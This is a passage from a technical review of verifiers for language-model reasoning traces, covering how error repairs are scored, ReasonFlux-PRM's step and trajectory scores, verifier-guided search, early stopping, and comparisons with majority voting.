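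Nyandwi and colleagues also report a *recovery rate*, the share of traces with a detected failure that still reach the right answer. On MATH-500, it was 40.8% for reasoning models and 17.8% for ordinary ones. On a set of logic questions, reasoning models had the lower rate, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%. This rate doesn't measure how often errors were repaired, because one of the failures is "lucky guess", defined as a right answer with wrong reasoning. Every lucky guess therefore counts as a recovery even though its error remains uncorrected.

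### What this means for recovery-aware verifiers

A verifier shouldn't give credit for reflection alone, since most reflections change nothing and doubt often accompanies wrong answers. Its ability to judge repairs matters mainly in the minority of traces that contain an error.

Within that minority, catching false repairs may matter more than recognising real ones. On average across Kang and colleagues' five problem sets, reflection corrected the final answer in a net three or four of every 100 Qwen3-8B traces, while about 15 still ended with a wrong answer. A verifier would therefore lose few right answers by rejecting all the corrected traces, but could let through many more wrong ones by accepting every trace that seems to correct itself convincingly.

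But these numbers cover only repairs made after the first candidate answer. Models probably fix many small errors before that, and a verifier trained on first-error labels gives those traces lower scores too. Nobody seems to have counted these earlier repairs, so the total benefit of recognising them is unknown.

The benefit may also shrink as models improve. In one family of models tested on visual mathematics problems, the gain from self-correction fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on the same problems, so it has less to repair. Repairs might matter as much as before on problems hard enough that the stronger model still makes mistakes.

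### Where the procedure can go wrong

**Hidden dependencies.** A model may use a claim without mentioning it. Suppose it decides in an abandoned branch that "from 1 to 100" excludes 100, and later writes "There are 19 multiples of 5" with no explanation. The 19 depends on that branch, even though the branch seems to have no effect on the answer. Checking each claim against its listed sources catches this error, because 19 doesn't follow from the question.

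The graph can't capture influences that leave no mark in the text. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of the written output, not of the model's hidden reasoning. The paper also warns that a single wrong link where several lines of reasoning meet can contaminate the final answer.

Missing links are more dangerous than extra ones because they can hide an unrepaired error, while an extra link may cause a false alarm. If five links connect the answer to an error and a model finds each one 95% of the time, it finds the whole chain only 77% of the time. Dropping uncertain links, as *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* does when the confidence is below 0.3, is therefore risky. It is safer to trace back from the answer twice, once with all the links and once with only the high-confidence ones. If an error appears only when all the links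 are used, a person or a stronger model can check the uncertain link.

A model may correct its count of the integers divisible by 2 or 5 from 70 to 60, then use 70 again several pages later. A verifier that overwrites the old count with the new one will miss this. A verifier can catch it by keeping both versions and linking each later claim to the version that claim uses.

An experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that abandoned reasoning can keep affecting later reasoning. They took 80 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b, all with wrong answers, and cut each one off after an abandoned branch. The models continued eight times from the original text, from a version with a short summary in place of the branch, and from a version without the branch. The table shows how often they reached the right answer.

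| Model and branch | Branch kept | Summary only | Branch deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Deleting the branch helped in every case, by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that models don't fully "unsee" their mistakes after backtracking. Every trace in the experiment had ended with a wrong answer, so the sample favours branches that did harm, and the effect may be smaller in an average trace. The experiment doesn't show that the models reused particular values from the branch, but it gives a verifier a reason to keep checking for those values after a repair.

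**Errors that cancel out.** If a trace goes from the false total of 70 to "100 − 70 = 40", the answer is right only because the two errors cancel out. The procedure reports both, as it should when the goal is to check the reasoning.

**Very long traces.** The number of possible links grows with the square of the number of steps. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a small language model to judge every pair of steps separately, which takes 21 judgements for the seven steps of trace A but 19,900 for a trace with 200 steps. Feng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues instead have a model read the whole trace once. This takes much less computation, but the model has to track every claim at once and may miss links between distant steps.

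Working backwards from the answer is a reasonable compromise. The verifier finds the claims the answer uses, then the claims those use, and so on, and checks only these. If the answer depends on 15 out of 200 claims, this takes about 15 searches and 15 checks, although each search may involve reading much of the trace. This method doesn't check the other 185 claims for errors, so anyone who needs labels for every step still has to go through the whole trace.

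## Scoring the trace and the final solution together

Tracing an answer back through a long trace can take many searches and checks. It would take less work to train one verifier that scores the trace and the final solution together. Zou and colleagues built such a verifier, ReasonFlux-PRM, after their pilot study suggested that existing verifiers were better suited to final solutions than to traces. ReasonFlux-PRM scores each step and also gives the whole trace a single *trajectory-level score*.

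### The score for a step

To prepare the training data, Zou and colleagues calculate three numbers for each trace step sₜ. The first compares it with the step aₜ at the same position in the final solution:

similarity = cos(Φ(sₜ), Φ(aₜ))

Here Φ is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the cosine is close to 1 when two texts are about the same thing.

For the *quality* term, GPT-4o reads the question, the earlier steps and the complete final solution, then judges whether the step is sound and makes progress.

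The *coherence* term compares the step with the one before it:

coherence = log [ exp(cos(Φ(sₜ₋₁), Φ(sₜ))/τ) / Σ exp(cos(Φ(sₜ₋₁), Φ(s′))/τ) ]

The sum runs over steps s′ from unrelated traces, and τ controls how much differences in similarity matter. Coherence is high when a step resembles the previous step much more than the unrelated steps do. Coherence can be negative without an abrupt jump. For example, if τ = 1, the step's similarity to the previous step is 0.6, and that of each of three unrelated steps is 0, then coherence is 0.6 − log 3, or about −0.5.

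The step's score is a weighted average of the three numbers. The weights come from the softmax function, which gives each number r a weight proportional to exp(r), so the largest number counts most.

Suppose a model is counting the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Its final solution will add the multiples of 2 and 5 and subtract the overlap, but at one point in the trace it writes, "Maybe I could look at the last digits instead." This step is sensible but has little in common with the final solution or the previous step. With invented values, its score works out like this:

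| Term | Value | exp(value) | Weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.2 | 1.221 | 0.285 | 0.057 |
| Quality | 0.9 | 2.460 | 0.574 | 0.516 |
| Coherence | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.141 | −0.071 |

The total is about 0.50, while a plain average would be 0.20. Without the quality term, the score would be −0.03. Zou and colleagues added the term to avoid penalising useful steps that don't resemble the final solution.

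### The score for the strategy

Good steps don't guarantee a good plan, so Zou and colleagues score the plan separately:

1. GPT-4o reads the trace and the solution and summarises the strategy as a *template*, a short list of reasoning steps.
2. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives the question and the template and solves the problem N times, following the template strictly. They used N = 5.
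3. The trajectory-level score, r_final, is the share of these attempts that reach the correct answer.

If four of the five attempts are correct, r_final is 0.8. This is only a rough estimate, since with five attempts the standard error is 0.22 for a template that works half the time.

ReasonFlux-PRM learns to predict both kinds of score by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the calculated values. The trajectory-level scores in the training data cover 1,000 examples from OpenThoughts-114K, a public set of DeepSeek-R1's traces and solutions in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. After training, the verifier no longer needs GPT-4o or the templates. To rank a complete output, it combines its predictions:

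total = average step score + α × trajectory-level score

where α sets the weight of the strategy.

### Choosing examples for fine-tuning

Zou and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version to choose 1,000 examples, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on them. The table compares the resulting model's accuracy, in percent, with that of one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples chosen by people.

| Examples chosen by | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
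|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0 | 33.3 | 84.8 | 47.5 |

The lead is 30 problems on MATH500, 12 on GPQA-Diamond and only two on AIME24. A separate experiment with different values of α shows that the two best-known results, 40.0 and 84.8, come from different settings:

| Test | α = 0.1 | α = 0.8 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
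| AIME25 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| MATH500 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 83.2 |

At α = 1.0, the model only ties the human selection on AIME24. Its lead on MATH500 is more robust, since it holds at every setting. Giving the trajectory-level score very little weight hurt performance on all three tests, which suggests that this score is useful. But Zou and colleagues didn't remove any of the three step terms, so their results don't show whether similarity and coherence help.

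It is also unclear where the 1,000 examples came from. Zou and colleagues say in one place that they chose them from the same 59,000 Gemini traces as the human selection, but in an appendix they say they chose them from OpenThoughts-114K. If the appendix is right, part of the gain could come from differences between DeepSeek-R1's traces and Gemini's rather than from better selection.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-N

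For reinforcement learning, Zou and colleagues combined the verifier's score with the usual reward for a correct answer:

reward = (1 − β) × answer reward + β × verifier's total score

They trained on 10,000 competition problems. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, are averages over 16 runs:

| Reward | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
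|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 50.2 | 38.3 | 89.6 | 47.1 |
| With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 51.2 | 40.8 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| With ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 54.6 | 44.2 | 94.8 | 51.6 |

ReasonFlux-PRM did best on all four tests and in the experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In another comparison with the same model and verifier, MATH500 accuracy was 93.8% instead of 94.8%, so a one-point difference may be noise.

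Choosing the fine-tuning data raised accuracy more than changing the reward did. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 74.0% on MATH500 after reinforcement learning with the answer reward alone. Fine-tuning it first on 1,000 examples chosen by ReasonFlux-PRM raised this to 84.8%, and also adding the verifier's score to the reward brought it to 89.8%.

Zou and colleagues also tested best-of-N with up to 16 candidates per question. ReasonFlux-PRM outperformed majority voting, Skywork-PRM-7B and the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, with an average gain of 6.3%. However, the model that wrote the candidates had apparently been fine-tuned on examples chosen by ReasonFlux-PRM. The test therefore doesn't show how well ReasonFlux-PRM ranks answers from a model it had no part in training.

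### Can the score recognise a repair?

None of the terms directly measures whether the model repaired an error, and the similarity term can be higher for unrepaired errors. In traces A and B of the counting problem, step 3 contains the same false claim that 70 integers are divisible by 2 or 5. The final solution for trace B repeats this claim, while the solution for trace A has 60 instead. Step 3 therefore matches the solution slightly more closely in trace B, where the answer still depends on the error.

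The quality term should correct for this, but GPT-4o's task is also harder in trace B, where the solution is consistent with the error. In trace A, the 60 in the solution is a strong hint that the 70 is wrong. GPT-4o also isn't a very reliable judge of steps, as the labelling study by Yang and colleagues showed.

The softmax weighting makes a missed error more serious, because a high value in one term can hide a low value in another. A false step with a similarity of 0.9, a quality of 0.2 and a coherence of −0.5 gets the same 0.50 as the sensible remark about last digits. Lower coherence can even raise the score. If the coherence of that remark fell from −0.5 to −2, its score would rise from 0.50 to 0.57, because the coherence term would lose almost all its weight.

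Pairing steps by position also requires the trace and the solution to have the same number of steps. Zou and colleagues assume they do, but traces are usually longer. In one of their examples, the trace has eleven scored steps and the solution nine. If the solution to the counting problem has two steps, "50 + 20 − 10 = 60" and "100 − 60 = 40", the formula compares step 2 of trace A, which counts the multiples of 5, with the final subtraction. It compares steps 3 to 7 with nothing. Comparing each trace step with the most similar step anywhere in the solution would be better.

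The strategy score does better with these two traces. A template from trace A would probably include subtracting the overlap, and GPT-4o's instructions list "correcting mistakes" among the things a template may contain. A template from trace B would leave the overlap out, so a model that followed it strictly would answer 30 and the score would be close to 0.

But this score measures whether *another* model can carry out the plan. Suppose a model plans to subtract the overlap but writes "50 + 20 − 10 = 50" and answers 50. The plan is sound, so all five attempts could succeed and r_final would be 1. Conversely, a correct solution to a hard problem gets an r_final of 0 if Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can't carry out the plan.

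The trained verifier may score traces more sensibly than the formulas it learned from. Zou and colleagues show its scores for two answers to a question that requires maximizing −a² + 1/b². In the wrong answer, the model minimizes −a² instead. The step score drops from 0.895 to 0.297 at this mistake and stays low, and the trajectory-level score is 0.197. The correct answer gets 0.949, and its passages of double-checking score above 0.9. Neither trace contains a repaired error, so the examples don't show whether the scores would recover after one.

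### Is it wrong to penalise exploration?

The similarity term tends to lower the scores of abandoned branches. This is a fault in a verifier, because an abandoned branch doesn't make the answer less reliable, but it may be useful for choosing training data. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces with fewer exploratory branches reasoned better than models fine-tuned on the full set. Removing the longest 20% of traces didn't have the same effect, so the benefit didn't come from length alone.

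This is another possible explanation for the fine-tuning results. ReasonFlux-PRM may select good training examples partly because it gives higher scores to traces that go fairly directly to the solution. If so, its success at selecting data is little evidence that it can distinguish corrected errors from uncorrected ones.

### Tests by other researchers

*Hard2Verify* tested ReasonFlux-PRM-7B on competition proofs. The model's balanced accuracy on single steps was 53.1%, barely better than guessing, compared with 57.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 64.2% for UniversalPRM-7B, another step verifier. ReasonFlux-PRM's F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracies on correct and incorrect steps, was only 22.4. The two figures for ReasonFlux-PRM imply an accuracy of about 93% on one kind of step and 13% on the other. It most likely marked nearly every step correct, as weak verifiers in this test tended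 to do.

The test used written proofs rather than traces, so it doesn't cover the task ReasonFlux-PRM was built for. It also required a fixed cut-off between correct and incorrect steps, which doesn't suit a score that combines quality with similarity and coherence. Still, there are better options than ReasonFlux-PRM for finding errors in a final solution.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, compared ReasonFlux-PRM with their own whole-trace scorer, the Thinking Reward Model (TRM). To train TRM, they turned each trace into a graph of linked steps and had DeepSeek-V3.2 compare pairs of traces for the same question. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the overall structure from a summary of the graph, and the individual steps from the main path to the answer. It also considered efficiency, marking traces down for needless branches and repeated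 checks. TRM learned from 103,000 of these comparisons to give the better trace a higher score.

On about 1,500 new pairs, ReasonFlux-PRM matched DeepSeek-V3.2's choice of trace 62.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% for TRM and 46.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. TRM had a large advantage because it was trained on the same kind of judgements. All the traces in these pairs had correct answers, so the test measures agreement about good style and structure more than the ability to find errors.

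The reinforcement learning results are more informative because they depend on known answers. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model trained | Answer reward only | With ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | With TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.5 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.4 | 23.2 | 24.2 |

ReasonFlux-PRM helped all three models, but by 0.5 to 2.8 points, while Zou and colleagues had reported gains of 2.2 to 6 points on single tests. The models and training problems were different. The reward was too:

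reward = answer reward × (1 − α + α × σ(trace score))

With α = 0.2, a wrong answer scores 0 however good its trace looks, and a right answer scores between 0.8 and 1. Zou and colleagues got their best results when the verifier's score had a weight of 0.8, so the smaller weight of 0.2 may explain some of the difference.

TRM also did well in best-of-N selection. On AIME24, using it to choose among 16 traces generated by Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 44.7% to 64.0%. This is surprising because TRM was trained only on comparisons between traces with correct answers. The result suggests that well-organised traces are more often right, but TRM never learned from a tidy but wrong trace like trace B.

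### Scoring the trace against a checklist

In tasks such as giving advice, there may be no correct answer to check and no single right way to reason. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, scored whole traces for such tasks with a checklist. GPT-4o compares a preferred response with a rejected one and lists what a good response to that request should take into account. A judge model then rates how well the trace covers each item, from 2 to 10. If s is the average rating,

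checklist score = max(0, (s − 6)/4)

so a trace that is merely adequate gets 0.

Traces with high checklist scores tend to lead to better responses, so adding the score directly would partly reward the same thing twice. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average, m, of the ratio between the checklist score and the response score. They add only the surplus:

surplus = max(0, checklist score − m × response score)

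Suppose a trace has a checklist score of 0.5, its response scores 0.6 and m is 0.5. The response score predicts a checklist score of 0.3, which leaves a surplus of 0.2. Liu and colleagues multiply the surplus by 0.05, so the bonus is only 0.01.

They trained five models with and without this bonus and had GPT-4.1 compare the responses. Averaged across three test sets, the models trained with the bonus won 7.7 to 10.9 percentage points more often than they lost. Subtracting the predicted part improved results for all five models. They compared checklists on only one model, where a separate checklist for each question worked better than a shared checklist or a general score for the trace.

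The subtraction wouldn't work the same way for mathematics. If wrong answers score 0 and right answers score 1, m is subtracted from a trace's checklist score only when its answer is right. With a checklist score of 0.5 and m = 0.5, a trace with a wrong answer would get a surplus of 0.5 and one with a right answer would get none. The checklist could be more useful, because it could include items such as "The answer uses the corrected total". ReasonFlux-PRM has no equivalent, but Liu and colleagues didn't test their method on mathematical repairs.

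### Reading ahead in the trace

ReasonFlux-PRM scores each step in a trace using the earlier steps and the final solution, but not the later steps, where any correction would appear. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that also reads the later steps. For each step, its input includes the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and everything that follows. It writes a short analysis of whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it is valid in itself and whether it still serves the question.

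Giving the verifier the later steps reduced how often it placed the first error at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7% of cases, largely because it stopped marking useful detours as errors. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.9 on PRMBench, compared with 67.4 for GenPRM-7B, a larger verifier that also writes an analysis. On ProcessBench, both scored 74.3. The two benchmarks consist of ordinary solutions, so the advantage on long traces is still unproven.

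Reading ahead also risks repeating the fault of Monte Carlo labels, because the verifier may excuse step 3 of trace A if the model later corrects it.

Another way to connect the two texts is to measure how strongly the trace supports an answer. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) does this for questions about images. Its method calculates the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer after writing the trace, and adds a reward that is high only when the model's actual answer is also right. In the counting problem, a model would probably assign 40 a high probability after trace A and a low one after trace B. But it would also assign 40 a high probability after a trace in which two errors cancel out, because the measure depends on the answer the trace leads to, not on whether the steps are sound.

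## Using verifier scores to select answers and guide search

There are two ways to use verifier scores while a model is answering a question. *Selection* uses them once, to choose an answer from several finished traces. *Guided search* uses them repeatedly while the model is still writing, to delete traces with low scores and extend the rest. Each of these decisions has to be made without the text the model would have written next.

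### Cutting a trace just before its repair

The most common form of guided search is *beam search*:

1. The model writes several versions of the next step.
2. The verifier scores each version together with the steps before it.
3. The search keeps the versions with the highest scores and deletes the others.
4. The model continues from the ones that remain, until they are finished.

According to *ReProbe* (2025), answer selection often uses the lowest step score in a finished trace, while beam search uses only the latest step score in an unfinished one.

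In trace A of the counting problem, the model makes its mistake in step 3 and finds it in step 5. The invented scores for the trace's seven steps were 0.95, 0.95, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Suppose a search compares trace A after step 4 with a vague trace that scores 0.6 on every step. The search would delete trace A one step before the repair, although selection by last-step score would have chosen it over the vague trace, by 0.95 to 0.6, once both were complete.

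A more accurate step verifier wouldn't prevent this, because trace A deserves a low score at step 4. The search should instead use the probability that the model reaches the right answer from there. If the model repairs the error 70% of the time and the vague trace succeeds 40% of the time, the search should keep trace A. If the model repairs the error only 2% of the time, the search should delete it. Monte Carlo labels estimate this probability, which makes them suitable for search even though it also makes them poor at locating errors.

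Bad decisions also accumulate. If a search keeps a promising trace 99% of the time at each step, only 37% of promising traces survive 100 steps.

### Guided search with seven models

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple guided search on four ordinary mathematics models and three reasoning models. Each model wrote five versions of every step, with a blank line marking the end of a step, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM selected the one to keep. The table shows accuracy in percent, first for a single unguided attempt and then with guidance. MinervaMath contains university-level problems.

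| Model | Type | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | Ordinary | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | Ordinary | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Ordinary | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
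| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

Guidance improved all 12 results for the ordinary models but lowered eight of the nine for the reasoning models, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. DeepSeekMath was also trained with reinforcement learning, but it doesn't write a long trace before answering, and it gained as much as the other ordinary models. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect that the long trace, rather than reinforcement learning, causes the drop.

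The ninth result is an exception, a 17.5-point gain for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench, which contradicts the paper's claim that guidance consistently fails to help reasoning models. The reasoning models' unguided scores on MATH500 look too low. R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 54% of the problems, while a model of similar size from the same family reached about 90% after further training by Zou and colleagues. For Qwen3-8B, counting a problem as solved if any of four attempts was right raised the score only from 74% to 75%. Perhaps the setup cut off long outputs or failed to read some answers, which could also have affected the guided results.

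The study doesn't compare its results with majority voting. Writing five versions of every step takes about as much computation as writing five complete solutions, so even the ordinary models' gains may not justify the extra computation.

### What the verifier responds to

To find out why guidance failed, Dontsov and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict the verifier's score from the activations in a single layer. For ordinary solutions, probes on the early layers predicted almost nothing, and only those in the second half of the network predicted the score well. For reasoning traces, probes explained more than 60% of the variation in scores from the second layer onwards. Early layers have done little processing, so this suggests that the scores for reasoning traces depend on superficial properties of the text.

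They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature they calculated

preference = a_R / (a_R + a_O)

where a_R is its average activation on text by reasoning models and a_O its average activation on text by ordinary models. A feature that responds equally to both has a preference of 0.5. The researchers found 50 features that were consistently above 0.7. Ten of these responded to mathematical content, such as the words "remainder" and "slope". The other 40, or 80%, responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and special characters.

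The 80% refers only to the 50 selected features, not to everything that affects the verifier's scores. The selection also favours formatting, because all the models worked on the same sets of problems but wrote very differently. Dontsov and colleagues do not report switching these features off to see whether the verifier's choices improve, which would be necessary to show that the features cause bad scores. They also note that they studied only one verifier.

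### When to stop the search

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, also found that beam search guided by a step verifier doesn't consistently beat methods without one on long traces. They attribute this to "step quality degradation". On average, step quality either rises to a peak and then falls, or falls from the beginning, so a search that continues after the peak chooses among increasingly poor steps.

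Their remedy, Z-Score Guided Early Stopping, ends the search when the scores seem to have peaked. A *z-score* measures how unusual a value is:

z = (r − μ)/σ

Here r is the verifier's latest score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores around it. If recent scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a new score of 0.70 has a z-score of −2. The rule adapts to each trace because it compares scores with their neighbours instead of a fixed cut-off. It did better than ordinary guided beam search and methods without a step verifier on several mathematics benchmarks and with models of different sizes.

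However, a single trace may not follow the average decline. Trace A's scores fall sharply at step 3 and recover at step 5. If a stopping rule ends only the guidance at step 3, the model can continue unguided and repair the error, but if the rule makes the model answer immediately, the answer will probably be wrong.

Stopping early doesn't require a verifier. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025) has the model produce a trial answer at certain points and ends the trace when the model is confident in that answer. Across 11 reasoning models and 10 benchmarks, this shortened traces by an average of 19.1% to 80.1% while raising accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%. The method needs no extra training, so a stopping rule that uses a verifier should outperform it. It could still stop trace A too soon if the model were confident in the 30 after step 4. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) concludes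 that no single stopping rule is best and that the choice should depend on the structure of the traces and the conditions under which the model runs.

### Why a larger search can do worse

A search looks for high scores, so it also finds traces that the verifier overrates. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) derives a lower bound on the chance that a beam search loses every *viable* trace, meaning every unfinished trace worth continuing. For a chosen score threshold, the bound has the form

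P(no viable trace survives) ≥ q × P(Binomial(n, r) ≥ w)

where q is the chance that no viable trace scores above the threshold, n is the number of other traces, r is the chance that each of them scores above it, and w is the number of traces the search keeps.

Suppose there is one viable trace, q is 0.5, r is 5% and the search keeps two traces. With seven other traces, the chance of losing the viable one is at least 2%. With 63 others, it is at least 41%, because two or more of them are likely to get undeserved high scores. A larger search doesn't always do worse, because it usually finds more viable traces too, which lowers q. The risk is greatest on hard problems, where viable traces remain rare however many traces the model writes.

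A longer search can also reach kinds of text that were absent from the verifier's training data. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes a known failure in which the verifier scores this unfamiliar text too highly. The paper's method uses a second model to predict when the verifier's scores are unreliable.

Scores are also less informative early in a solution. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), the correlation between the verifier's score and the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Several kinds of tree search, including beam search, failed to beat best-of-N although they used more computation. This would be expected if the most important choices between branches came early, when scores are less informative.

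### Step verifiers compared with a majority vote

Selection avoids the pruning problem, but a step verifier still has to beat a majority vote, which needs no verifier. Lightman and colleagues (2023) showed that it can do so on ordinary solutions. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Is PRM Necessary?* with two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B as the step verifier and scored each candidate by its lowest-scoring step.

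They also tried a method they call Self-PRM, in which each reasoning model judges its own candidates. The table shows their results with 32 candidates per problem, converted from percentages to numbers of problems solved. Of the 78 problems, 30 are from AIME24, 30 from AIME25 and 18 from CNMO24, a Chinese competition.

| Method | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64 | 64 |
| Step verifier | 64 | 63 |
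| Model judges its own candidates | 67 | 66 |
| At least one candidate is right | 71 | 71 |

Results from Feng, Chen and colleagues show little difference between step verifiers and a majority vote, although the researchers say that step verifiers often do worse. In 24 comparisons across both models, three competitions and four numbers of candidates, the step verifier did better in two, worse in five and equally well in 17. The differences were about one problem each. The last row of the table shows that even a perfect selector could have solved only seven more problems than the majority vote, so the test had little chance of revealing a useful verifier.

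Self-PRM looks better, but with 64 candidates its lead was only two problems for each model. It also requires the model to reason about every candidate again, and the same extra computation could instead generate more candidates for a majority vote.

The models judged solutions poorly on the problems where a verifier was most needed. On one CNMO24 problem, only three of QwQ-32B's 64 solutions were right, so a majority vote was unlikely to pick the right answer. QwQ-32B accepted 55 of them, of which only two were right. On ProcessBench, it also did worse on harder problems, correctly judging 83% of solutions to problems it could solve itself and 72% of solutions to problems it couldn't.

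### Whole-answer verifiers

A whole-answer verifier is also called an outcome reward model. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* compares four types of verifier. Each type judges either steps or whole answers, and either outputs a score directly or writes an analysis first. The researchers tested them on mathematics and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, including law and medicine.

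On mathematics, step verifiers that output a score directly did better than whole-answer verifiers that do the same, as in earlier work. On the 14 subjects, these two types performed about equally well. The step verifier that writes an analysis did worst of all four types, while the whole-answer verifier that writes one did best and improved results in every subject.

One reason may be that errors in step scores add up. If a trace's score is the product of its step scores, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms:

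log score = log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log r_T

If the error in each term has variance v and the errors are independent, the sum of T terms has variance T × v, so a trace with ten times as many steps has ten times the variance. A whole-answer verifier produces only one score, so its error need not grow with length. The paper proves a more general version of this result. Its experiments use the lowest step score instead of the product, but this also becomes riskier as traces get longer, because one wrongly low step score gives the whole trace a low score.

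The other reason is that step verifiers miss corrections of earlier errors. Whole-answer verifiers did better than step verifiers on ProcessBench solutions that contain at least one wrong step but end with the right answer, which make up about 15% of the total. The whole-answer verifiers' performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so they were using the reasoning and not just recognising the answer.

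This test doesn't show that whole-answer verifiers recognise repairs. Some of these solutions may have reached the right answer by luck, and a verifier that accepted all of them would get a perfect score. The solutions are also short and come from ordinary models, as do most of those in the 14-subject experiment. The case for using whole-answer verifiers on long reasoning traces therefore depends more on the argument about length than on direct evidence.

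### Search can work with a verifier trained on traces

The best evidence in favour of guided search comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Instead of a step verifier, they trained a value model, which predicts whether an unfinished trace will end with the right answer. They produced its training data as follows:

1. For each of about 50,000 mathematics problems, four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, wrote a total of 14 traces.
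2. The researchers cut each trace at four random places.
3. The smallest model completed the solution once from each place.
4. Each completion got one of three labels: correct, incorrect or unfinished.

Removing the problems that the smallest model never solved left about 45,000 problems and 2.5 million examples. Nobody had to define or label individual steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter value model learned to predict the label from any point in a completion, and its score is the probability it assigns to "correct".

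The search compares blocks of 4,096 tokens instead of single steps. A block this long can contain both a mistake and its correction, so the corrected total of 60 would often appear before the search keeps or discards trace A. Even if a block ends between the mistake and the correction, the value model can give it a high score if models usually recover from that point.

At the end, the search takes a *weighted majority vote*, which adds up the scores of all traces with the same answer. If two traces answer 40 with scores of 0.3 and 0.4, and one answers 30 with a score of 0.6, 40 wins by 0.7 to 0.6, whereas best-of-N would choose 30. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that the weighted vote worked much better than choosing the trace with the highest score.

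The table shows average accuracy on four competitions, the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament). The solver was the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a budget of 256 traces per problem. Its accuracy with a single attempt was 19.4%.

| Source of scores | Weighted vote, no search | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model trained on traces | 43.2 | 45.7 |
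| Math-Shepherd step verifier | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| None (simple majority vote) | 39.7 | |

The Qwen verifier added almost nothing to a majority vote, consistent with the results of Feng, Chen and colleagues. The value model gained 6.0 points, but 3.5 came from weighting the votes on finished traces. Search contributed the other 2.5 points, or about three of the 120 problems, and results varied by 1.0 to 1.4 points between runs. The evidence is therefore stronger for training a verifier on traces than for using it to search.

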